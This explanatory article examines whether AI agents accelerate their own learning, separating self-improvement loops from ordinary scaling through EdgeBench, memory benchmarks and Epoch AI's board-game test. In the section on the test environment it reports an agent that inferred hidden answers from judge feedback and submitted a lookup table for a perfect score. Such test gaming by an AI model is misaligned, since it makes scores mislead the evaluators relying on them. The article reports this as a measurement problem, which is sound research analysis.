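# Can AI agents speed up their own learning? Telling a self-improvement loop from ordinary scaling

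## What would it mean for an AI agent to speed up its own learning?

In July 2026, ByteDance's AI research division, Seed, reported in *EdgeBench* (2026) that the speed at which AI agents learn from long, realistic tasks doubles about every three months. Some news reports took this to mean that agents speed up their own learning. For example, Chen (2026) wrote in *China’s ByteDance discovers new scaling law that could sustain AI boom* that agents "can double their learning speed every three months by interacting with real-world environments".

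ByteDance described a trend across successive models, while the news version describes something that happens inside an agent as it works. The difference matters for forecasting because a trend that depends on growing budgets slows when the budgets stop growing, while a process that builds on its own results might continue.

### The parts of an agent

An agent is a language model that acts in a software environment over many steps, using tools and seeing the results. For example, an agent asked to make a program run faster reads the code, edits a file, runs the tests, reads the error message and edits again, perhaps for hours. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also mentions taking actions on the web and delegating work to other agents.

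The language model at the centre of the agent is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine what text it produces for a given input. Developers set the weights during training, adjusting them gradually using huge amounts of text and practice problems. Around the model sits the harness, the software that runs its tools, manages its memory and keeps it working. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, describes a simple harness as fixed instructions that precede every request to the model, code that carries out the model's tool requests, and code that turns its reply into an answer a grader can score. Some authors call the harness scaffolding.

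A model can take into account only the text in its context window, which has a limited size. Instructions, the history of the job and any saved notes share that space. According to *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), the window's contents are the main influence on the quality of each response. When a long job outgrows the window, the harness has to shorten the history or move parts of it into files.

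An agent can change in two ways. Training alters its weights, which affects every later task. An agent can also learn while it works, with its weights unchanged, because the result of each attempt stays in the context window or in a file and shapes the next attempt. Environment learning, the subject of ByteDance's study, is this second kind of change, in which an agent improves at a task through feedback it receives while working on it. Some of what it learns this way is lost when the task ends. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this temporary working state from lasting changes to the weights or the harness. It describes changes to the weights as slower and more stable, and changes to the harness as faster and easier to reverse.

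### Four processes called self-improvement

*Learning to Self-Evolve* (2026) observes that researchers have used "self-evolution" for many different concepts. The older, broader term "recursive self-improvement" also varies in meaning. METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, notes that some writers apply it to any feedback at all and others only to fully autonomous growth. Here, a self-improvement loop means a process in which a gain in a system's ability raises the rate of its later gains. At least four processes are called self-improvement, but only some of them can form such a loop.

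**Progress within one task.** An agent's score rises during a job because the agent corrects its work in response to tests, error messages or a grader. The agent drives this progress, but it mainly improves the work rather than itself. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, do not count a corrected program as lasting improvement of the agent unless the weights or the harness have also changed. Still, early work in a job can help later work. *EdgeBench* gave Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, 12 hours on each of 17 tasks, as one continuous run or as six separate two-hour attempts with everything erased in between. The continuous runs averaged 43.0, against 36.1 for the best of the restarts, so the gain came from more than having several tries. A small loop could even form within a job, since an agent that spends its first hour writing a fast simulator may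 learn more from every later hour. But if the simulator isn't kept after the job, the agent starts the next task unchanged.

**Learning carried between tasks.** In this kind of learning, the agent keeps something after a task ends, such as a tool, a written strategy or a note about a past mistake. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) includes this persistence in its definition and also requires that the change come from the agent's own experience. *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) describes a chess experiment based on this idea. The experimenters froze the weights and started every game in a fresh context window, so that only saved tools, strategies and notes could pass from one game to the next. After each batch of games, the agent revised what it had saved. The experimenters measured progress on games that the agent had no access to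 while making those revisions. Claude Fable 5 went from 37.5% of the available points to about 73% over 20 rounds of revision, while several other models' scores hardly changed.

In that experiment the agent improves its own harness, which is closer to what "its own learning" suggests, but this is not yet a loop. Ren and colleagues distinguish saved skills that do a job, such as collecting wood in a game, from saved skills that edit the agent itself. In chess, for example, a better opening helps a player win games, while a better method of reviewing lost games helps the player find better openings and might also lead to a better method of review. Liu and colleagues call the mechanism that proposes, tests, selects and applies changes the improver, and they stress that a better agent need not be a better improver. For a loop between tasks, the improver must get better too, or at least the saved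 gains must make further gains come faster.

ByteDance's doubling describes **faster learning in newer models**. The study compared models released since September 2025 by how much each gained in two hours. Developers made the improvement between models by training and releasing new ones, and an older model's work on the test tasks need not have contributed anything to its successor. On the Russian technology site iXBT, a subheading in Darth Sahara's (2026) *ByteDance заявила о двукратном росте скорости обучения ИИ-агентов каждые три месяца* presents agents as able to speed up their learning through long work on real tasks. That wording attributes the improvement to the agents' work instead of the developers'. A difference between generations is not itself a self-improvement loop, but a loop could have helped produce it if older models helped to make the newer ones.

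AI systems can help build better AI systems. The essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a small example, autoresearch, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. An agent proposes a change to the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for a few minutes and keeps the change only if the model's prediction error falls. After about 700 experiments, the agent had found about 20 changes that carried over to the full training run. Together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by about 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. People and the agent make these improvements together, since people choose the goal and the test.

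This process can form the widest loop, in which better models make AI research more productive and that research yields better models. The 11% saving would complete that loop only if it led to a more capable agent and that agent found the next savings faster. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) treats self-improvement as a property of the whole research system rather than of a single agent. That system may include human researchers, computers, tests and the organisations that release new models.

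### Level, speed and acceleration

An agent's level is how good it is at a given moment. Its speed is how fast that level rises, and acceleration is an increase in that speed. The scores below are invented and show one agent's level during an eight-hour task.

| Hours worked | Score (level) | Points gained in the last two hours (speed) | Change in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – | – |
| 2 | 30 | 20 | – |
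| 4 | 42 | 12 | −8 |
| 6 | 49 | 7 | −5 |
| 8 | 53 | 4 | −3 |

The agent's level rises in every period, but by less each time, so its speed of improvement is falling and its acceleration is negative. A journalist could truthfully write that the agent "keeps learning", and a reader could easily take that to mean that what the agent learns helps it learn faster.

Real agents show the same pattern. Over the full set of tasks in *EdgeBench*, Claude Opus 4.8's average score was 39.0 after two hours and rose to 45.7, 48.1, 49.8, 50.9 and 51.3 at two-hour intervals. The gains shrank from 6.7 points to 0.4, so the average score was not accelerating. Shrinking gains do not prove that an agent has become worse at learning, because some slowing is natural on a scale with a ceiling, where the agent earns the easy points first.

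Agents can also rank differently by level than by learning speed. Across three board games, Singh and colleagues estimated how many percentage points each agent gained per $1,000 spent on learning before its improvement levelled off. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, gained at a rate of 298 points and Claude Fable 5 at 57, yet Claude Fable 5 ended with the higher score. Measuring gain per hour or per game instead of per dollar might give another order, so a claim about learning speed should state its unit.

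ByteDance measured learning speed as points gained in two hours, which gives one number for each model. In the invented table, that number is 20. If a newer model gained 40 points in its first two hours, it would have learned twice as fast as the older one. But it might then gain only 8 points in the next two hours and 2 in the two after that. Newer models can therefore learn faster than older ones even if every model slows down as it works.

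### Which rises in speed count as self-acceleration

Suppose the agent in the table had gained 15 points in its last two hours instead of 4. Its speed would have risen, but several ordinary events could explain that. For example, an engineer might have moved the job to a faster computer, or the last part of the task might have been easier. In either case, the agent would not have sped up because of anything it had learned, and an agent that had learned nothing so far might also have sped up with the same help.

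Now suppose that by the sixth hour the agent had written a testing tool that let it check fifty ideas an hour instead of five. An earlier gain caused this rise in speed, and an experimenter can test this by removing the tool and seeing whether the speed drops back. Self-acceleration therefore requires both that the speed rises and that it rises because of what the agent itself achieved earlier. A curve of scores alone can't establish the second condition, because it doesn't show what would have happened without those achievements.

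A self-improvement loop can also exist when learning is slowing down. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) describes a system that rewrites its own improver, and compares the original improver with the rewritten one from the same starting point and on the same budget. Between the second and fifth rounds, the gain per round fell from 4.9 points to 0.7 with the original improver, and from 7.2 to 1.4 with the rewritten one. The rewriting helped, since the gains were larger in both rounds, but progress still slowed because the system was running out of things to fix.

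Conversely, extra effort can speed up progress and make the improver seem better when it isn't. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) proposes checking for this by freezing the improver, continuing the search for better agents, and measuring how much of the gain remains, since that part comes from searching more.

### Ordinary scaling, the rival explanation

Newer models might learn faster only because their developers put more compute (the computing power spent on AI), data and human research into them. This is ordinary scaling, in which AI progress does not speed up further AI progress. It is a serious alternative explanation to a self-improvement loop because these inputs can also grow exponentially, multiplying by a fixed factor in each period.

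Two laboratories can have identical records of faster learning for different reasons. Suppose each releases a model every three months, and successive models gain 2, 4, 8 and 16 points in their first two hours on a set of tasks. The first laboratory doubles its compute before every release. Its models learn at a rate proportional to that compute, and none of them helps with research. The second keeps its compute, data and staff fixed, but each model makes the staff so much more productive that the next one learns twice as fast.

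Let *v* be the learning speed of the newest model and *g* a constant growth rate. In the first laboratory, learning speed is proportional to compute, *v* = *cK*, where *c* is a constant and compute *K* grows as e^(*gt*). In the second, learning speed grows in proportion to itself, d*v*/d*t* = *gv*. In both, *v* = *v*₀e^(*gt*), where *v*₀ is the starting speed, so learning speed doubles every (ln 2)/*g*. Strict proportionality to compute is a simplification, but the curve stays exponential whenever multiplying the inputs by a fixed factor multiplies learning speed by a fixed factor.

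The two laboratories' results match until the first stops adding compute. Its next model then gains 16 points again, while the next model from the second laboratory, which was never adding compute, gains 32. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes this condition in its definition of self-sustaining acceleration, which requires AI systems to speed up progress while outside inputs such as human labour and compute stay fixed. The definition is stricter than a steady doubling, because the percentage growth rate must itself rise. A loop that produces a constant doubling time is exactly at the threshold, and slightly weaker feedback would make each doubling take longer than the last. A smooth exponential is therefore no special sign of a loop, though lengthening doubling times could easily go unnoticed in a record of less than a year.

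Real laboratories can resemble both imagined ones at once, adding compute while their researchers hand more work to agents, so a curve of their results combines the two effects. Burtsev concludes that rapid growth is "neither necessary nor sufficient evidence" that a loop has begun to amplify itself. Large budgets can produce fast progress without such a loop, and the early growth from an amplifying loop can be too slow for anyone to notice. In his model, telling the cases apart requires estimating, over several generations of AI models, how much each improvement in AI adds to later research and how quickly that research becomes harder.

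## Why might experience compound, and do agents carry what they learn into later tasks?

An agent could speed up its own learning, without waiting for a newer model, if the experience it gained on one task helped it learn more from the next. The argument that experience compounds in this way has four premises:

1. Long tasks give an agent information that is missing from its training data.
2. The agent can store that information as notes, code, tools or skills (saved instructions for a type of task).
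3. What it has stored makes later exploration cheaper, because it no longer has to rediscover the same things.
4. Cheaper exploration lets it learn more in an hour, and so store more, which means that each hour of experience makes the next more productive.

David Silver and Richard Sutton, who work on reinforcement learning (training AI systems through trial, error and reward), made the general case for learning from experience in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). As VentureBeat summarises it, they expect AI systems to rely less and less on human data and to improve by interacting with the world to gather their own. According to Crouse's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* (2025), they present agents that learn this way as the path to superhuman intelligence.

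The premise about new information comes from Silver and Sutton, as does the broad expectation that agents will improve by using it. The more specific claims about storage and more efficient exploration come from researchers who build memory for agents. VentureBeat describes Silver and Sutton's paper as conceptual and forward-looking, so the evidence has to come from other sources.

The premise about new information is the easiest to accept. *EdgeBench* gives private records and internal tools as examples of what training data lacks, and adds that even published data usually omits the trial and error behind experts' results. An agent that spends a week on a company's software can learn which tests are unreliable and which documents are out of date, things it could not have learned from earlier training. The other premises are less certain because the agent has to keep what it learns in a form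 it can use later.

### Where experience can persist

The simplest place to keep experience is the context window, which needs no special software but eventually fills up. A longer history can also help one model and hurt another. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested this in *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, where agents repeatedly play an obscure board game and take notes as they go. The group compared shortening the history whenever it reached 250,000 tokens (fragments of text, often shorter than a word) with waiting until the window was about 90% full. Shortening it early lowered Claude Fable 5's score by 11.9 percentage points but raised the score of GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, by 13.3.

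An agent needs files for work that outlasts its context window. Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues argue in *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) that an agent must be able to run continually without forgetting before it can learn continually, and that this ability lies in the harness rather than the model. Their design has several levels, from short time scales to long ones, and each level keeps a file of limited size that summarises the level below. Summaries save space but lose detail, and an agent can't always tell which details will matter.

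Notes can also be wrong or useless. Generality Labs, which audits benchmarks, examined Epoch AI's test in July 2026. It found that agents left contradictions in their notes and often filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategies.

A memory store is a searchable collection of past experience. *Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple one, ExpRAG. After each task, it saves the task, the agent's answer and whether the answer was right. Before a new task, it retrieves the most similar records and shows them to the model. This works only if the retrieved records are worth imitating. On AlfWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 59% of the time with ExpRAG, but only 25% when the store also held failures. With ReMem, a more elaborate system in which the agent prunes and reorganises its records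 while it works, including failures lowered success only from 66% to 57%.

An agent can also save additions to its harness, such as a script that runs a set of checks, and some agents rewrite the harness's own code. Reusing a script takes less work than rewriting it, but a growing collection can hurt performance. Salesforce AI Research's *EvoHarnessBench* added tools, skills and specialist agents in stages and retested agents on tasks they had already solved. Backward transfer, the change in performance on earlier tasks after later additions, was −34.7% in the worst case, although the model's weights had not changed. The experimenters chose these additions, so an agent that selected its own might lose less. In *ContinualSkillBench*, where agents build up skills over a long series of tasks, stronger models benefited more reliably than weaker ones from maintaining those skills.

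Finally, developers can train the model on the agent's experience. The lessons then take up no space in the context window and need no search, but new training can damage old abilities, and training on wrong answers would teach the model mistakes. *Continuous Learning from Executable Environments* (2026) describes a system that trains only on verified practice. In one experiment, the model practised predicting what Lua programs would print, which a computer can check by running them. The benefit carried over to an exam from outside the practice environment for the first two rounds of Lua training, and for the first round in a second experiment with the text editor Vim.

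The researchers could not measure whether further rounds would keep working, which is the result that matters most for compounding. They also liken the first Vim round to distillation, in which a model learns from a larger model's outputs, so the gain from that round may not come entirely from the model's own experience.

### Results on sequences of tasks

Earlier work helps later work within a single job: in *EdgeBench*, continuous runs beat repeated restarts. To find out whether experience also helps between jobs, researchers give an agent a series of related problems and compare it with an identical agent that starts afresh on each one. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) has six such series, on subjects including sales forecasting, disease studies, software repair and poker against an opponent with exploitable habits. The benchmark has 301 problems in all, according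 to Snorkel AI's public leaderboard.

In one series, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. An agent that works out these conventions early can answer later questions with fewer queries. Halfway through, the experimenters rename tables and change some formats, so part of what the agent has learned is no longer true.

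Asawa and colleagues define gain as the improvement that comes from memory, divided by the largest improvement that was possible:

gain = (score with memory − score without memory) / (maximum score − score without memory)

For example, an agent that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has gained 15 of the 60 points it could have gained, or 25%. The best of the 12 systems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full history of earlier problems in its context window, had an average gain of 25.4% over the six series.

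Five of the systems used the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which makes it easier to see how much the form of memory matters. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

| How GPT-5.4 kept its experience | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0, a store of automatically extracted memories | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.3 |
| Full history in the context window | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, which shortens the history | 14.6% | $27.2 |
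| ACE, a playbook of lessons | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.8 |
| A notepad that the agent edits | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.3 |

Agentic context engineering (ACE) updates its playbook after every problem. It cost more than three times as much as keeping the full history but gained less than half as much. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the history outperforms dedicated memory systems, although Mem0 did equally well with this model.

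On the first problem after a task changed, when an agent has to rely on what it learned from the earlier version, neither ACE nor the full history helped GPT-5.4 much. Most of the gain came from repeated exposure to the same version of a task, and agents often kept early, mistaken beliefs even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. This is weak support for the premise that stored experience reduces the effort of later exploration, since exploration matters most when something is new.

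Wei and colleagues turned ten existing datasets into sequences of tasks and found larger effects with models from 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average success rate in four interactive environments was 24% without memory, 49% with a history of earlier tasks and 78% with ReMem. ReMem also cut the average number of steps on AlfWorld from 22.6 to 11.5, so stored experience can greatly reduce the number of steps later tasks take. But on datasets of separate questions, in subjects including mathematics, science and economics, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose only from 0.54 to 0.58.

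Wei and colleagues found that ReMem helped more on datasets whose tasks were more alike, with a correlation between task similarity and benefit of 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.56 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Task order also mattered in two of the environments, where ExpRAG's average success rate was 69% when the hard tasks came first and 57% when the easy ones did. This fits poorly with the compounding argument, because a learner that keeps improving would normally move from easier tasks to harder ones.

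Newer models learned no more from practice than older ones in Epoch AI's test on the board game Earthborne Rangers. In the game, a player explores a wilderness, manages a deck of cards and tries to complete up to 21 objectives. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that scores stayed roughly flat over as many as 30 games. Recent models scored better than older ones because they started higher.

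One reason was that agents explored too little. Epoch AI estimated that the strongest deck might allow twice the score of the weakest, yet agents tried few decks, and Claude Opus 4.8 tried only about a quarter as many as some older models. Poor notes were only part of the problem, since a guide written by an experienced player added just 2 to 3.5 objectives. A more detailed guide later had a larger effect.

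By October the results had changed. Epoch AI now measured learning by comparing an agent's best score in two games after eight practice games with its best score in two games without practice. Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives after practice in one experimental setting, and other leading models completed two to three more. In a later analysis, *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten games.

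The comparison with humans is rougher than the one between models. People can't forget a game and start again, so Epoch AI compared each person's last two games with their first two. Epoch AI notes that this may exaggerate how much people learned, because they knew their early games would not count.

Skyfall AI, a startup that wants its agents to run whole companies, reported a less favourable result in July 2026. It built a benchmark to test how models adapt as business conditions change. According to Gizmodo's *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*, Skyfall found that current models did well on simple tasks but struggled when decisions had long-term consequences. Poor planning could explain this as easily as a failure to learn, and only a comparison with memory-free agents could show which is responsible. Skyfall also has a stake in the result because it is developing its own alternative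 to today's language models.

The company has also released a business simulation named MORPHEUS. gmagazine's *Skyfall AI Releases MORPHEUS* lists results for four methods, which all score far below the theoretical upper limit. These methods are learning algorithms such as PPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning, rather than leading language models, so their scores have little bearing on whether today's agents learn on the job.

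### A one-time benefit and a growing one

Agents can therefore carry experience into later tasks, though unevenly. Compounding requires that and more. In an invented example, a certain kind of task takes 10 hours without experience, and two agents with different memories work through five such tasks.

| Task | Hours needed by agent A | Hours needed by agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
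| 3 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

On its first task, agent A learns how the company organises its files, which saves four hours on every task after that. Its total savings keep growing, but its speed rises only once. Agent B learns something on each task that cuts the time for the next by a fifth. Its experience compounds because finishing tasks faster also lets it gain experience faster.

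A benchmark that reported only averages would miss the difference, since agent A averages 6.8 hours per task and agent B 6.7. Agent B can't keep improving at this rate forever. If every task took a fifth less time than the one before, it would finish an endless series of them in 50 hours. The practical question is how long it can sustain that rate.

Telling the two patterns apart requires looking at how the benefit changes over a series. Asawa and colleagues published curves showing this for their best system. On three of the six series, including poker and software repair, memory made little difference at any point. In sales forecasting, the score with memory rose by the third problem and then held steady, like agent A's speed.

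In their radio-monitoring series, the agent receives 90 scans of a frequency band and has to work out which channels transmitters use, including transmitters that are currently silent. Its advantage over a memory-free agent grew steadily as it filled in its map of the channels. But this is accumulation rather than compounding. The scans arrive on a fixed schedule, so knowing five channels doesn't help the agent find the sixth any sooner, and there are only 13 to find.

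Epoch AI's board game provides similar but incomplete evidence. Epoch AI gave some agents 18 games instead of 10, but dropped these longer runs in September 2026 because the extra games had little effect for their cost. The runs ended before Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 appeared, so they don't show whether those models would keep improving.

The same game also gave a clear example of a one-time benefit. GPT-6 Astra's score jumped when it worked out how to exploit a card that bypasses much of the game's difficulty, and Epoch AI banned the card so that the test would not depend on a single trick. Such a discovery can be very valuable, but an agent gains little from making it again.

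As an agent's memory grows, it takes more work to search and maintain, and it contains more entries that may be out of date. The net benefit of adding a lesson can therefore fall even if each new lesson is as useful as the last. For experience to compound, the agent has to get better at choosing, correcting and finding its lessons at least as fast as the collection becomes harder to manage.

A direct test would measure how fast agents learn rather than how well they score. Experimenters could take one agent with 10 tasks of experience and another with 100, give both an unfamiliar kind of task, and track their improvement. If the more experienced agent started higher but improved at the same rate, its memory would have raised its scores but not its rate of learning. If it also improved faster, its experience would have made it a better learner. The task would have to be hard enough that the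 agent that started higher still had plenty of room to improve. Asawa and colleagues come close to this test by measuring performance on the first problem after a change, but that captures only where the agent starts.

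## What did the study that reported a three-month doubling measure?

The three-month doubling comes from the smaller of two experiments in ByteDance's study. That experiment compared how many points successive models gained in their first two hours on 18 long tasks. In the main experiment, five models worked on 134 long tasks, including those 18, while the researchers tracked how each agent's score rose over 12 hours. Agents in the main experiment learned more slowly the longer they worked.

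### The tasks and the test environment

*EdgeBench* is the name of both the study and its benchmark. ByteDance researchers worked with experts in each field to find realistic tasks that an agent could keep improving at for many hours. They chose 134 tasks in six families and scored each from 0 to 100.

| Family | Tasks | Example | Claude Opus 4.8's average after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and machine learning | 39 | Reconstruct a gravitational-wave signal from detector data | 48.5 |
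| Software engineering | 36 | Rewrite the version-control program git in another language | 67.4 |
| Combinatorial optimisation | 19 | Plan delivery routes with time windows | 36.5 |
| Professional knowledge work | 19 | Write five parallel English exams with answer keys | 47.0 |
| Formal mathematics | 13 | Complete a computer-checked proof of a case of Fermat's Last Theorem | 55.0 |
| Games and simulators | 8 | Write a program that plays the dungeon game NetHack | 39.3 |

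On the tasks for which ByteDance recorded their effort, human experts needed 57.2 hours on average and up to 320 hours for the largest. The researchers left out tasks that depend mainly on vision, such as operating a graphical interface, because a low score there could reflect poor perception instead of poor learning. They also wanted tasks on which no current agent could reach the maximum score, but all five models scored 100 on one, which was to build a system that processes streams of data.

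Each agent works in an isolated software environment that contains the task's materials and some tests it can run as often as it likes. A separate judge environment holds hidden tests. When the agent submits its work, the harness copies it to the judge, runs the hidden tests and returns feedback, such as a score, a pass rate or a diagnosis of what went wrong. This feedback is slower than the agent's own tests but more reliable. The harness also scores the work at fixed intervals without showing the agent the result, and it restarts agents that crash or stop early.

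An agent can exploit the feedback even when it can't access the hidden tests. While ByteDance was developing a fluid-dynamics task, one agent made more than 400 submissions and used the errors the judge reported for each case to work out the hidden answers. It then submitted a lookup table that scored a perfect 1.000, while the best attempt that used real physics scored 0.165. On a score curve, this would look just like fast learning. ByteDance revised or dropped the affected tasks and limited feedback and submissions, but *EdgeBench* acknowledges that these measures don't rule out every such exploit.

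The five models were Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, and two Chinese models, GLM-5.1 from Z.ai and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The GPT models ran in OpenAI's Codex harness and the others in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model made three 12-hour runs on every task, for 402 runs per model, and its weights stayed fixed throughout. The five models' runs total about 24,000 hours, and longer runs and side experiments bring the study to roughly 38,000. Service outages spoiled some runs, especially for GPT-5.4, so a few task averages use only one or two runs.

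### The curve that fits the average run

On a single task, scores tend to rise in jumps. In one 12-hour run on the gravitational-wave task, GPT-5.5 submitted its work 224 times, but only 27 submissions raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. After four hours, its best score was 52.3. The judge's feedback showed that the weakest part was the model of how the two colliding objects moved. The agent concentrated on that part, which raised its best score to 59.7 within the next hour, and it finished the run at 67.0.

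Averaging over all 134 tasks smooths out the jumps. ByteDance plots each run's best score so far, which can never fall, and finds that the averages closely follow a log-sigmoid curve. This curve is S-shaped when the time axis is logarithmic, so that each equal step along the axis multiplies the time by the same factor. Its formula is

*S*(*t*) = *S*max / (1 + (*t*mid/*t*)^*b*)

where *S*(*t*) is the average best score after *t* hours. Three numbers describe each model's curve:

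- *S*max is the ceiling that the curve approaches. ByteDance treats it as the score an agent can attain over the period studied, which may be lower than what it could reach with much more time.
- *t*mid is the time at which the score reaches half the ceiling.
- *b* is the steepness. A larger *b* concentrates progress in a narrower range of times around *t*mid.

For example, if the ceiling is 60, the midpoint is one hour and *b* is 1, the score is 30 after one hour, 40 after two, 45 after three and 50 after five.

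The fit has an average R² of 0.998, meaning the curve accounts for 99.8% of the variation in the average scores over time. Such a close fit is unsurprising, because an average of hundreds of rising curves is bound to be smooth, and many formulas with three adjustable numbers can closely follow a smooth rising curve. Even a straight line on a logarithmic time axis has an R² of about 0.97 on Claude Opus 4.8's six scores at two-hour intervals.

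As a harder test, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 6.5 hours of the 12-hour run and used it to predict the rest. The typical error was below one point for all five models. This accuracy is useful, but average scores rose by only 2.0 to 4.5 points between the sixth hour and the twelfth, so there was little change to predict. The formula also fitted longer runs well, with an R² of at least 0.993 for 28-hour runs on 80 tasks and 72-hour runs on 18 tasks.

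Other S-shaped curves fit almost as well as the log-sigmoid. Across the 12-, 28- and 72-hour runs combined, the log-sigmoid's typical error was 0.390 points, compared with 0.398 for the log-probit, 0.402 for the log-Gompertz and 0.404 for the Weibull. A straight line on a logarithmic time axis fit clearly worse, with an error of 0.717. The data therefore support an S-shape that levels off, but differences of at most 0.014 points on a 100-point scale are too small to identify the right formula. *EdgeBench* acknowledges this and chooses the log-sigmoid because of a theory about how agents learn.

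### A theory of expanding frontiers

The theory treats a task's score as the sum of many small units, such as a test passed or a lemma proved. Each unit is locked until the agent earns it and stays unlocked afterwards. The central assumption is that unlocked units help unlock others. For instance, once a program runs at all, the agent can debug it, and a proved lemma makes later proofs easier. The agent then progresses at the frontier between unlocked and locked units.

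The derivation has four steps:

1. Let *x* be the unlocked share of the attainable score, so that *x* = *S*/*S*max. Each locked unit opens at random, at a rate proportional to the total help it receives from the unlocked units.
2. Suppose this help is spread evenly enough that the amount crossing the frontier depends only on how much is unlocked and how much is still locked. Progress is then proportional to *x*(1 − *x*). It is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slow at the end because little remains to be unlocked.
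3. Suppose also that each step up in difficulty multiplies the necessary searching by the same factor. If that factor is ten, an agent that searches at a steady pace might complete the first step in one hour, the second after about 10 hours and the third after about 100. The difficulty it can handle grows with the logarithm of time.
4. Together, these assumptions give d*x*/d(ln *t*) = *bx*(1 − *x*), and the solution of this equation is the log-sigmoid curve.

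In this theory, the steepness *b* is the speed at which unlocked units open up others as the agent moves up in difficulty, divided by the rate at which the necessary searching grows with difficulty. So the theory does contain a feedback loop within each task, and a force that works against it.

The equation describes a task with very many small units, while real tasks have jagged curves. *EdgeBench* proves that the average over many tasks approaches a single smooth log-sigmoid if certain conditions hold, and it lists ways in which they can fail:

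- A few large units, such as one decisive proof, may carry much of the score, which leaves visible jumps in the average.
- Bottlenecks or long chains of prerequisites may keep help from spreading evenly. Progress can then stall for long periods or come in several bursts.
- Longer work may bring new parts of a task within reach, so that the ceiling moves.
- Tasks may differ too much in their midpoints or steepness. Their average can still be smooth and S-shaped without obeying the equation.
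- The environment may have a timetable of its own, such as a daily data update, in which case logarithmic time is the wrong measure.

The actual tasks don't seem to meet the condition about similar midpoints. On a task to extend a Python testing tool, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 68.0 after two hours and finished at 70.2. On a task to trace the source of groundwater pollution, it averaged 7.5 after two hours and finished at 48.4. The averages fit well anyway, so a good fit does little to confirm the theory.

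The fit also doesn't show that early progress helps later progress. The log-probit curve has almost the same error, and it describes an agent working through items of varying difficulty without assuming that solving one makes another easier. The Weibull curve can describe repeated independent attempts. *EdgeBench* suggests telling some of these curves apart by the score at which progress is fastest. In logarithmic time, this is half the ceiling for the log-sigmoid and the log-probit, but about 37% of it for the log-Gompertz and 63% for the Weibull. Because this test can't separate the log-sigmoid from the log-probit, evidence that early progress helps later progress has to come from experiments that take an agent's experience away.

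### Learning slows down during a run

All five models gained less and less as they worked. The table shows the average over all 134 tasks.

| Model | Score after 2 hours | Gain, hours 2–4 | Gain, hours 4–6 | Gain, hours 6–8 | Gain, hours 8–10 | Gain, hours 10–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 6.7 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 5.3 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
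| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 4.3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The only exception to the slowdown is DeepSeek-V4-Pro's gain of 1.0 points after one of 0.9, a difference too small to matter.

An S-shaped curve might seem to imply that agents speed up early in a run, before the first two-hour mark. In logarithmic time, the fitted curve does get steeper until it reaches half its ceiling. But an hour is an hour of clock time, and in clock time the formula gives

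d*x*/d*t* = (*b*/*t*) *x*(1 − *x*)

The factor *x*(1 − *x*) grows until *x* reaches one half, while *b*/*t* shrinks from the start. Learning accelerates only while the first effect outweighs the second. Taking the logarithm of the speed and differentiating with respect to ln *t* gives

d ln(speed)/d(ln *t*) = *b*(1 − 2*x*) − 1

This is positive only when *x* is below (*b* − 1)/(2*b*). Since *x* can't be negative, the curve can accelerate only if *b* is greater than 1. The acceleration ends when *x* reaches that value, which happens at

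*t* = *t*mid((*b* − 1)/(*b* + 1))^(1/*b*)

For example, with a *b* of 2 and a midpoint of one hour, learning speeds up for the first 35 minutes, until the score reaches a quarter of the ceiling, and then slows down. However large *b* is, learning stops speeding up before the score reaches half the ceiling.

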